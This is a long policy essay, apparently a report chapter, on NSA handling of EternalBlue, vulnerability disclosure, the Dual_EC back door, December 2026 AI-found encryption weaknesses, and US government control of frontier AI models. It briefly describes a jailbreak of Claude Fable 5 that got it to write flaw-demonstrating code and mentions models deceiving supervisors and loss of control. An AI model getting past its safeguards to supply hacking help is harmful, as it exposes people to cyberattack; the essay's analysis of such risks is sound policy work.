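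In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. The public still does not know who they were or how they got the tools. After learning of the theft, the NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue for anyone to download.

Four weeks later, on 12 May, a worm called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It scrambled their files and demanded a ransom. The attack slowed the same day, after the British researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address that the worm checked before doing damage. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. Estimates of the worldwide cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion or more.

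*Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (National Audit Office, 2017) found that the WannaCry attack disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five hospital trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere, and the NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The health department later put the cost at £92 million, mostly for restoring computers. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) found about 6% fewer admissions at infected hospitals but no increase in deaths.

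NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it destroyed data while disguised as ransomware. It crippled Ukrainian banks, ministries and hospitals, then spread through the networks of international companies with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. The drug company Merck put its initial losses at about $870 million. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

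No cyber event so far has come close to being existential in scale. Even NotPetya cost only about 0.01% of the world's annual output. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, but engineers restored it within hours. EternalBlue is useful evidence about how a security agency loses control of a dangerous technology, but we can learn little from it about how likely a computer attack is to end civilisation.

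### Who was to blame?

Microsoft had released its patch two months before WannaCry struck, and it would have stopped the worm from spreading to any computer that had it. The NHS's digital agency had told trusts in March and again in April to install it. Most of the infected NHS computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the patch was available for them at no charge. The agency had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. NotPetya caused even more damage six weeks after WannaCry, when the need for the patch was widely known.

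The NSA's defenders are therefore partly right to argue that it did what it should once it knew about the theft, and that careless users were to blame for the damage that followed. But hospitals often cannot update a computer without checking that a scanner or patient-record system will still work, and two months is a short time for a large organisation. Microsoft could also have repaired the flaw five years earlier if the NSA had reported it, and far more computers would have had the patch by 2017. Because of the secrecy, most administrators did not know that someone had stolen a working tool for exploiting the flaw, so they saw the March patch as one urgent update among many.

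The NSA bears more of the blame for WannaCry than for NotPetya. WannaCry depended on EternalBlue to spread. NotPetya used EternalBlue and another stolen NSA tool, but it also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to enter patched ones. Earlier disclosure would probably have prevented most of the damage from WannaCry but only some of the damage from NotPetya. North Korea and Russia chose to launch the attacks, but a security agency has to plan for enemies using any tool they can obtain.

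The NSA may also have underestimated how easily rivals could copy its tools without breaking into its systems, since each attack gives the target a chance to learn how the tools work. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of NSA tools in March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group had probably obtained them by studying an NSA attack.

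### How the government decides what to disclose

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the US government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. It dates from 2010, but the White House published its rules only in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. A review board meets monthly, with representatives from the CIA, the departments of Defense (including the NSA), Justice (including the FBI), Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the Office of Management and Budget, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Companies, hospitals and the public have no seats on the board, and the NSA runs the secretariat.

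An agency that finds or buys a zero-day submits it to the secretariat, which notifies the other agencies. They have five working days to say whether the flaw concerns them and whether they agree with the proposed decision. If the agencies cannot agree, the board votes, and a dissatisfied agency can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it normally reviews the flaw again every year.

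The published criteria begin with defence, requiring officials to consider how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to discover the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. They weigh this against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing or military operations, including whether another method would work as well. They also consider the effect on American companies and on relations with other countries.

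These are sensible questions, and the answers to most of the defensive ones would have favoured disclosing the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, since it was severe and Windows ran on most of the world's office computers. It is not publicly known whether the board ever reviewed it. The rules also have gaps, because an agreement with a foreign government, or with a company that sold the flaw, can keep a flaw out of the process. This could encourage agencies to buy flaws on terms that prevent disclosure.

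Very few figures are public. In 2015 the NSA said that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. Makers had already fixed some of the remaining 9%, and the agency kept the others for reasons of national security. The government released its first public annual figures in 2025, reporting that it had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year but not how many it had kept. Ten of the 39 had already been reviewed in an earlier year, which suggests that repeated reviews sometimes change a decision. Even a high disclosure rate would leave a serious risk if the government kept a flaw like the one EternalBlue exploited.

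Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the process favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. If so, it leaves out some of the most consequential discoveries the government could make.

### How long flaws stay secret

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends on nobody else finding it. Ablon and Bogart, at the RAND Corporation, tested that assumption in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), using data on more than 200 zero-days, and tools for exploiting them, that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The flaws remained secret for an average of 6.9 years after their discovery. In a typical year, other people found and published about 5.7% of those in a stockpile. The NSA kept EternalBlue for five years, which was not unusual by these figures.

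Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined about 4,300 flaws reported to software makers and estimated that 15% to 20% had more than one discoverer within a year. Their estimate differs from RAND's partly because their flaws were ones that many researchers were looking for, while RAND's came from specialists who wanted flaws that would last. Neither sample includes flaws that foreign intelligence agencies had found and kept secret, so RAND's figure in particular may understate how often a rival already has the same flaw.

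If others find a fraction *r* of secret flaws each year, the chance that no one else has found a given flaw after five years is (1 − *r*)^5.

| Flaws that others find each year | Chance that a flaw stays exclusive for five years |
|---|---|
| 5.7%, from RAND | 75% |
| 15% to 20%, from Herr and colleagues | 33% to 44% |
| 50%, a hypothetical rate | 3% |

A constant rate is a simplification, since a quarter of the flaws RAND studied became public within about 18 months and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine years. But the table shows how quickly the argument for secrecy weakens as flaws become easier to discover.

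AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Flaws used to last for years because few people had the skill and patience to find them. Anthropic wrote in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* (July 2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in a very wide range of software without human help. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that advanced AI was already helping adversaries to find and exploit flaws at scale, The Record reported.

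RAND's numbers are therefore out of date. Rivals who run similar models on the same code will probably find many of the same flaws, so flaws should stay secret for less time and be discovered independently more often. That makes a hidden flaw less valuable to the NSA and more dangerous to everyone else, which strengthens the case for disclosure. It could also tempt an agency to use a flaw quickly, before it loses its value. The size of the change is uncertain, and a board that meets monthly and considers flaws one by one may struggle to keep up.

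Defenders may gain more in the long run, because they can repair a flaw permanently. In an open letter in August 2026, technology companies predicted that AI-assisted attacks would become more frequent and more complicated, but said AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix old weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But users still have to install the repairs, and the NHS had not done so in two months.

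### A mixed record on encryption

The NSA also advises the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that writes the government's encryption standards. Companies around the world adopt these standards, so a weakness in one can expose far more people than a flaw in a single program.

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977, and the NSA reviewed it. According to its own declassified history, the agency helped IBM strengthen the tables that scramble the data. The tables, which critics suspected of containing a secret weakness, protected DES against a powerful method of attack that academics did not publish until 1990. IBM had known about the method since 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request.

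The NSA also wanted a shorter key, the secret number that locks and unlocks a message. It asked for 48 bits, IBM wanted 64, and they compromised on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so the compromise made DES 256 times easier to break by trial and error than it would have been with a 64-bit key. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman calculated that a $20 million machine could find a key within a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. At that speed a 48-bit key would have taken about 13 minutes and a 64-bit key about 20 months.

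The NSA thus made DES stronger against everyone except those who could afford an enormous computer, which in the 1970s mainly meant the NSA itself. This protected ordinary users for about 20 years. NIST chose the replacement, AES, through an open international competition won by two Belgian cryptographers.

The random-number generator Dual_EC, which NIST adopted in 2006, was much worse. Computers need unpredictable numbers to make secret keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual_EC used two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a type of equation whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. At each step the generator multiplied both points by a secret number *s*. It used *s* × *P* to make the next secret and released most of *s* × *Q* as its random output. Suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number *d* for which *P*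 = *d* × *Q*. Then

*d* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × (*d* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*

and that person could use one output to calculate the next secret, and with it every later output. Without *d*, nobody had a practical way to do this.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft cryptographers, pointed out the danger in 2007, though they did not claim that anyone knew *d*. Documents Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the NSA had put a back door in the standard. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in a widely used product, though RSA denied ever trying to weaken its products (Freedom Bunker's *It’s About Keeping It From You* (2026)). NIST withdrew its recommendation in 2014. The next year the House of Representatives voted 383 to 43 to stop NIST from spending money to consult the NSA or the CIA about altering standards, but Congress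 dropped the measure from the final bill.

A back door is safe for its maker only while nobody else can use it. Juniper Networks, an American company, used Dual_EC in its firewalls with a *Q* of its own. In 2012 intruders secretly replaced that *Q* in Juniper's code with their own, which let them decrypt traffic that the firewalls were supposed to protect. The design let them choose a *Q* whose secret number they knew, so they did not need to steal the NSA's. Juniper discovered the change only in 2015. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway et al., 2016) reconstructs the attack.

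After Dual_EC, people had good reason to distrust other numbers from the NSA. In the late 1990s the agency had supplied the "seeds" for a set of elliptic curves that NIST standardised in 2000. A one-way scrambling function turned each seed into a number that fixed the shape of a curve. This prevented the designers from choosing a curve directly, but they could still have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only they knew about. The NSA never explained where the seeds came from.

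Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that an internal Claude model had taken less than half an hour to work out where the seeds came from. An ordinary random-number generator, started from a computer's clock, had produced them. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. A back door is now much less plausible, because someone searching for a weak curve would hardly have needed such an ordinary procedure. The NSA seems to have behaved innocently in this case, but its silence left people suspicious for 26 years.

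### The discoveries of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

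Three days earlier, on 2 December, the NSA and two other agencies had said in a joint public statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attack by future quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency also told them to remove several widely used methods, but did not say that anyone had broken them. A cryptography researcher quoted in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* called such a public warning from the NSA "quite rare".

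Britain confirmed the discovery the next day. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, who called it new and valid. The NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to use it. He said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. The agency kept its target of moving the highest-priority systems to it by the end of 2030, and OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems by mid-2027.

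Before the announcements, Schneier (2026) noted in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that a result cryptographers would publish is very different from one that breaks real traffic. Outsiders have tried to infer which kind this is. Valsorda suspects an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. According to Soghoian, Schneier has since heard from a source he trusts that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken" in the technical sense, which need not mean that anyone can use the attack in practice. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. The curve was generated from an NSA seed, but a flaw in the general mathematics would not mean that the agency had rigged it.

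The NSA handled these weaknesses better than it handled EternalBlue. It helped to warn the public and directed users to stronger standards, as far as anyone knows before an attack. But two companies had found the weaknesses independently, so the agency could hardly have expected to keep them secret, and the episode is weak evidence of what it would do with a weakness that only it knew about. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses and had been exploiting them, which nobody without access to classified files can answer.

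Anthropic handled another discovery more openly. On 30 November it published theoretical attacks on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards, after showing them to the government and an independent group of cryptographers. The group promptly judged that the attacks posed no threat to encryption in use. Outside experts cannot check the withheld weaknesses in the same way, but publishing a usable attack would have been much riskier, so Anthropic may not have been able to handle those weaknesses as openly.

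It is also too early to judge what the government did before December. Anews' *Hugging Face CEO calls AI encryption warning risky, scary* (2026) relays an Axios report that the companies began warning the NSA in the summer about their models' unexpectedly fast progress, and that the administration asked them to pause the work. A pause could keep dangerous methods away from thieves. It could also preserve the NSA's ability to read foreign messages, or leave defenders unprepared if China makes the same discoveries. OpenAI and Anthropic cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. Clément Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, called for more openness and objected that two companies could create such a risk for the world.

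The methods are now a target for theft, as EternalBlue was, and if someone steals them, a patch cannot undo all the damage. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. New encryption will protect future messages but not those that a foreign agency, or the NSA itself, has already stored.

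## Frontier AI under US national-security control, 2024–2026

As of December 2026, the United States has no Manhattan Project for AI, and private companies still design, train and own the country's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). But officials have used contracts, export controls and a secret testing framework to influence who may use those models and for what. Their conduct is the most direct evidence of how American security officials treat safety when they have power over AI, though it is weaker evidence of how well they would run an AI laboratory, since they have not run one.

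### The 2024 recommendation and the Genesis Mission

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" its top recommendation. It wanted Congress to fund a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least as capable as people at every mental task. The plan included long-term government contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and the highest priority for AI in defence procurement. The recommendation addressed the danger from China but not accidents or loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Critics noted that the commission gave little evidence that Beijing was running such a race. Congress has not created the programme.

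A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. Under the order, the Department of Energy is connecting its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories so that AI systems can propose and run experiments in fields such as fusion and materials. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and about 20 other companies agreed to take part. The department owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, so the mission brings frontier AI closer to the security establishment. But the mission is a research programme using commercial models and gives the department no authority over how companies build them.

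### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision.

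That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes Anthropic's response. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

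On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it. At 3.47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation soon afterwards. The government had never before publicly applied that label to an American company, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

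The Pentagon had a serious argument that a commander cannot rely on a tool if the supplier may object to a lawful order, and that elected governments should decide how to fight wars. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The America First Policy Institute, which is sympathetic to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates.

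The argument justifies choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but it is a poor reason to call Anthropic a saboteur. Once the Pentagon has installed a version of Claude, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see what soldiers ask it, so the company had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions. The Pentagon also tests each version before using it. In court the government dropped the claim that Anthropic had a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

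Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Judge Lin struck down one, finding that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not its motives, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and might use them to block work the Pentagon considered necessary. The dissenting judge wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds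 Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but other agencies may use Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree. The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

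One of Anthropic's two objections was a technical warning from the people who knew the model best. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable, but replied that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto. Naval Reactors depends on people reporting faults early, and punishing the one supplier that reported a weakness gives the others a reason to keep quiet. Still, the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The two sides disagreed about whether anyone outside the Pentagon could hold it to such a limit.

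### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Officials began drafting an order on testing such models before their release. One early draft would have made the tests mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May because he feared the order would make the United States lose its lead over China. He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

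*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) orders several agencies, including the NSA, to develop a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold on it. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is above the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The access period ends when the developer releases the model to those partners, although news reports often described it as 30 days before public release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement.

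Companies can choose whether to join the scheme, but they cannot refuse the label. The policy researcher Christopher Koopman pointed out that they can neither see nor contest the test behind it (Breaking Defense, *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*). Trump's adviser David Sacks welcomed the shorter period because companies could take part without delaying a release. That made the scheme easier to join, but the Thresher's shipyard tested the submarine's pipe joints on a similar condition, that the tests did not delay the ship.

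The NSA is a reasonable choice for judging models' hacking ability because it employs some of the world's best hackers and can test models against methods that no civilian agency may see. Keeping the benchmark secret also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to the test. But the agency's two missions conflict here too, since a model that finds zero-days is as useful for spying as for defence. The order provides for rules on how officials may use the models they receive, but does not set them. It also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find flaws and distribute patches. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order provides no new money for this.

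The order's largest gap is that it covers a narrower range of dangers than President Biden's order of October 2023, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

| | Order of 2023 | Order of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Initially, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Those above a secret threshold of hacking ability |
| Dangers in the definition | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, evasion of human control | Cyber capability |
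| Developers' duty | Report safety tests to the government | None, but may offer early access |

Hacking ability deserves attention, as the cryptography discoveries of December 2026 confirmed. But a model could score poorly on a hacking test and still help someone make a pathogen, or deceive the people supervising it. The order does not require anyone to check for either, although laboratories were reporting misbehaviour by their own models that summer. The access period also applies only when a release is planned. If loss of control began with a model that a laboratory used only internally, for instance to help build its successor, the order might never involve the government.

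A presidential memorandum of 5 June partly fills the gap, though its main aim is to get frontier models to security staff faster. It requires only the AI systems that security agencies adopt to be "steerable, and controllable". It also tells the agencies to help companies protect their data centres and models, which addresses the fear of theft that Aschenbrenner and others use to justify a government project.

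The government has a civilian testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within NIST. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models with their safeguards removed. It has published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. However, the Congressional Research Service found that CAISI's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public reporting, so outsiders can learn little about most of its work. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that CAISI should lead the evaluations, while the June order gives NIST only a consultative role.

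### The June 2026 shutdown

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models, the Commerce Department required a licence for two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model, and the company had not released it widely because of its hacking ability. Fable 5 was a version for the public with extra safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon had reported a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. They prompted Fable to look for software flaws, and in one case it wrote code demonstrating a flaw, according to The Free Press Journal. The government feared that anyone could use the method to get Mythos's hacking ability.

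Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. From then on, any foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign employees, needed an export licence to use either model, even inside the United States. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had not ordered a general shutdown, but Anthropic cut off all users because it had no time to prepare and no reliable way to check their nationality.

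Anthropic replied that the reported jailbreaks were "simple" and that other public models had similar weaknesses. Its executives went to Washington to negotiate. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the safeguards were now good enough for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, but he did not release Fable. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, citing a new assessment of "diversion risks", roughly the chance that the models would reach people who were not meant to have them. The next day Fable returned for users worldwide, while Mythos returned only for vetted American organisations (News Anyway, *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks*, 2026). Anthropic had added safeguards against the method Amazon found and agreed to work with the government on standards for security tests.

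The government had good reasons to act quickly. It had a credible report that a model with unusual hacking ability was open to misuse, and publishing the details might have taught criminals the method. The episode also supports part of the case for state control, because the government took a frontier model out of use almost immediately with one letter, a kind of power that no safety official at Hanford or Rocky Flats had.

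It is much harder to show how far the shutdown reduced the danger. The clearest gain is the improved safeguards, but Anthropic might have added them without a shutdown if officials had told it privately about the problem and set a deadline. If other models had the same weakness, attackers could have used those instead. Because the controls applied by nationality, an American criminal could legally have kept using Fable under the letter, while a foreign safety researcher at Anthropic could not. Defenders also lost access to both models, though Anthropic's older ones stayed available. No public evidence shows that the shutdown stopped an attack, though there might be none even if it did.

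Another critic, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, argued that the government had enormous power over frontier AI but no legal standard for when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The letter may have had a political motive, since it went to a company that was suing the administration. But the government also asked OpenAI that month to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners, which suggests that concern about hacking was at least part of the reason. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) makes a similar point. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive safety tests but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

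### A framework nobody can read

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, and the White House said they had finished on time. It would not reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Members of Congress criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" approach that week, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). The framework was still secret in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) could not establish which models the framework covered or whether participating companies could still share models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release the framework.

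Keeping the hacking tests secret is justified, since publishing them might give attackers ideas. But the government could publish the threshold for review, the deadlines, the appeal procedure and the rules on what officials may do with a model without revealing the tests. In 2017 it published similar rules for its decisions on software flaws, and outsiders were able to spot the gaps in them.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The label fairly describes the incentives, since a company thinking of declining would remember what happened to Fable. It is less clear whether an informal licensing system makes anyone safer. A licensing authority with published standards can refuse a dangerous model and defend the refusal in court. Under the present arrangement, a company cannot know in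 advance what it has to fix, and the public cannot tell whether officials approved a model because it was safe or because the company made concessions on something else.

### Maven and the Minab school

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video with AI. It has since become a targeting system built by the software company Palantir. The system combines satellite images, drone feeds and other intelligence, suggests targets, and helps officers assign weapons to them. A 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that an Army unit using Maven could do with about 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

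The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Planners had probably chosen many of these targets well before the war, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each one. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, and Freedom Bunker relays a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the war even after the talks collapsed.

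One strike hit a school in the southern city of Minab and killed about 120 children. The school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guards base and had reportedly once been part of it. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

AI's role is still disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike, and that he did not know what part Claude had played in this one, if any. Outdated intelligence has caused such disasters without AI. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA misidentified the building, partly because its databases listed the embassy at an old address. But a system that lets 20 people do the work of 2,000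 also leaves fewer people to notice that a building has become a school. Investigators would need to know how the school got onto the target list and how long anyone spent checking the target. Until the Pentagon releases its findings, the strike is strong evidence that its checks failed, but it does little to establish whether AI caused the failure.

The Pentagon had been cutting the staff who do such checks. In May 2025 Hegseth reduced its independent testing office from 94 people to 46, saying this would save more than $300 million a year. Congress had created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. Early in 2025 the Pentagon had also moved to close the offices responsible for reducing civilian deaths, including a centre required by law. These offices dated from a reform that followed an August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten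 civilians, seven of them children. Most of their staff had reportedly gone by the time of the Iran war.

Nobody has shown that these cuts led to the Minab strike. The testing office evaluates systems and does not approve individual targets. But the civilian-harm staff helped commanders learn where civilians lived and gathered, the kind of knowledge that would have mattered at Minab.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully follow its users' intentions. One part of the strategy was titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Accepting imperfect alignment is dangerous for the most capable systems, because alignment is what prevents loss of control. Commanders facing a capable enemy may be right to accept it for many other tools, such as those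 that translate documents or schedule repairs.

### State control in China

The Chinese government has more formal power over its AI companies than the US government has over its own, but no public evidence shows that it runs a secret crash programme. Private companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot build the country's leading models. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their models with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment, much of which concerns political content. In 2025 the press reported that the authorities had restricted travel by some of DeepSeek's staff and advised other leading researchers to avoid the United States.

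Chinese companies, however, let anyone download many of their most capable models, so they cannot recall a model as Anthropic recalled Fable. Procurement documents show that the Chinese military wants to use DeepSeek's models, but outsiders know very little about how it tests them. Chinese standards bodies published a framework in September 2025 that, unlike the American order of June 2026, lists loss of control among the dangers of AI, but the framework is voluntary.

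Public evidence for the race the commission described in 2024 is therefore still thin. There could still be a race, since a secret Chinese project might leave as few public traces as Biopreparat did. But good intelligence on China's AI work would cost far less than a crash programme to beat it, as it would have in the race with Germany.

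## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The results of the eight national-security programmes, from the Manhattan Project to the control of frontier AI, varied too much for state control alone to explain why some were safe. The last column of the table is the least certain because it concerns what would probably have happened without each programme.

| Programme | Danger it was meant to reduce | Dangers it created | Could a safety objection stop work? | What secrecy did | Did work slow when the first reason vanished? | Likely course without it |
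|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A German bomb | Arms race | No | Failed against Soviet spies | No | A bomb some years later |
| US nuclear arsenal | Soviet attack | Accidents, false alarms, nuclear war | Rarely | Protected designs, kept accident data from engineers | Partly, after 1991 | Disputed, perhaps a large conventional war |
| US naval reactors | Soviet naval power | Reactor accidents, waste | Yes | Protected designs, while radiation figures were public | Partly, after 1991 | Diesel submarines |
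| US bomb factories | Falling behind in weapons | Pollution, plutonium fires | Rarely | Hid releases from neighbours | Production ended around 1990, partly over safety | Fewer weapons, made more slowly |
| US biological weapons | German or Japanese germ attack | Accidents, ideas for rivals | Little evidence | Failed to keep methods from Moscow | No, it ran for 24 more years | A Soviet programme with less to copy |
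| Soviet biological weapons after 1971 | Supposed American weapons | Leaks, epidemics | Apparently not | Hid a treaty violation for 17 years | No | A smaller, older programme |
| NSA hacking and codebreaking | Foreign threats | Stolen tools, weakened standards | Not over EternalBlue | Left a Windows flaw open for five years | The threats remain | Earlier repairs, less intelligence |
| Control of frontier AI | Hacking, a Chinese lead | Less candour from companies, unchecked power | Officials forced two models offline | Hides the testing rules | Too early to judge | More reliance on companies' own tests |

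### Guarding objects and guarding information

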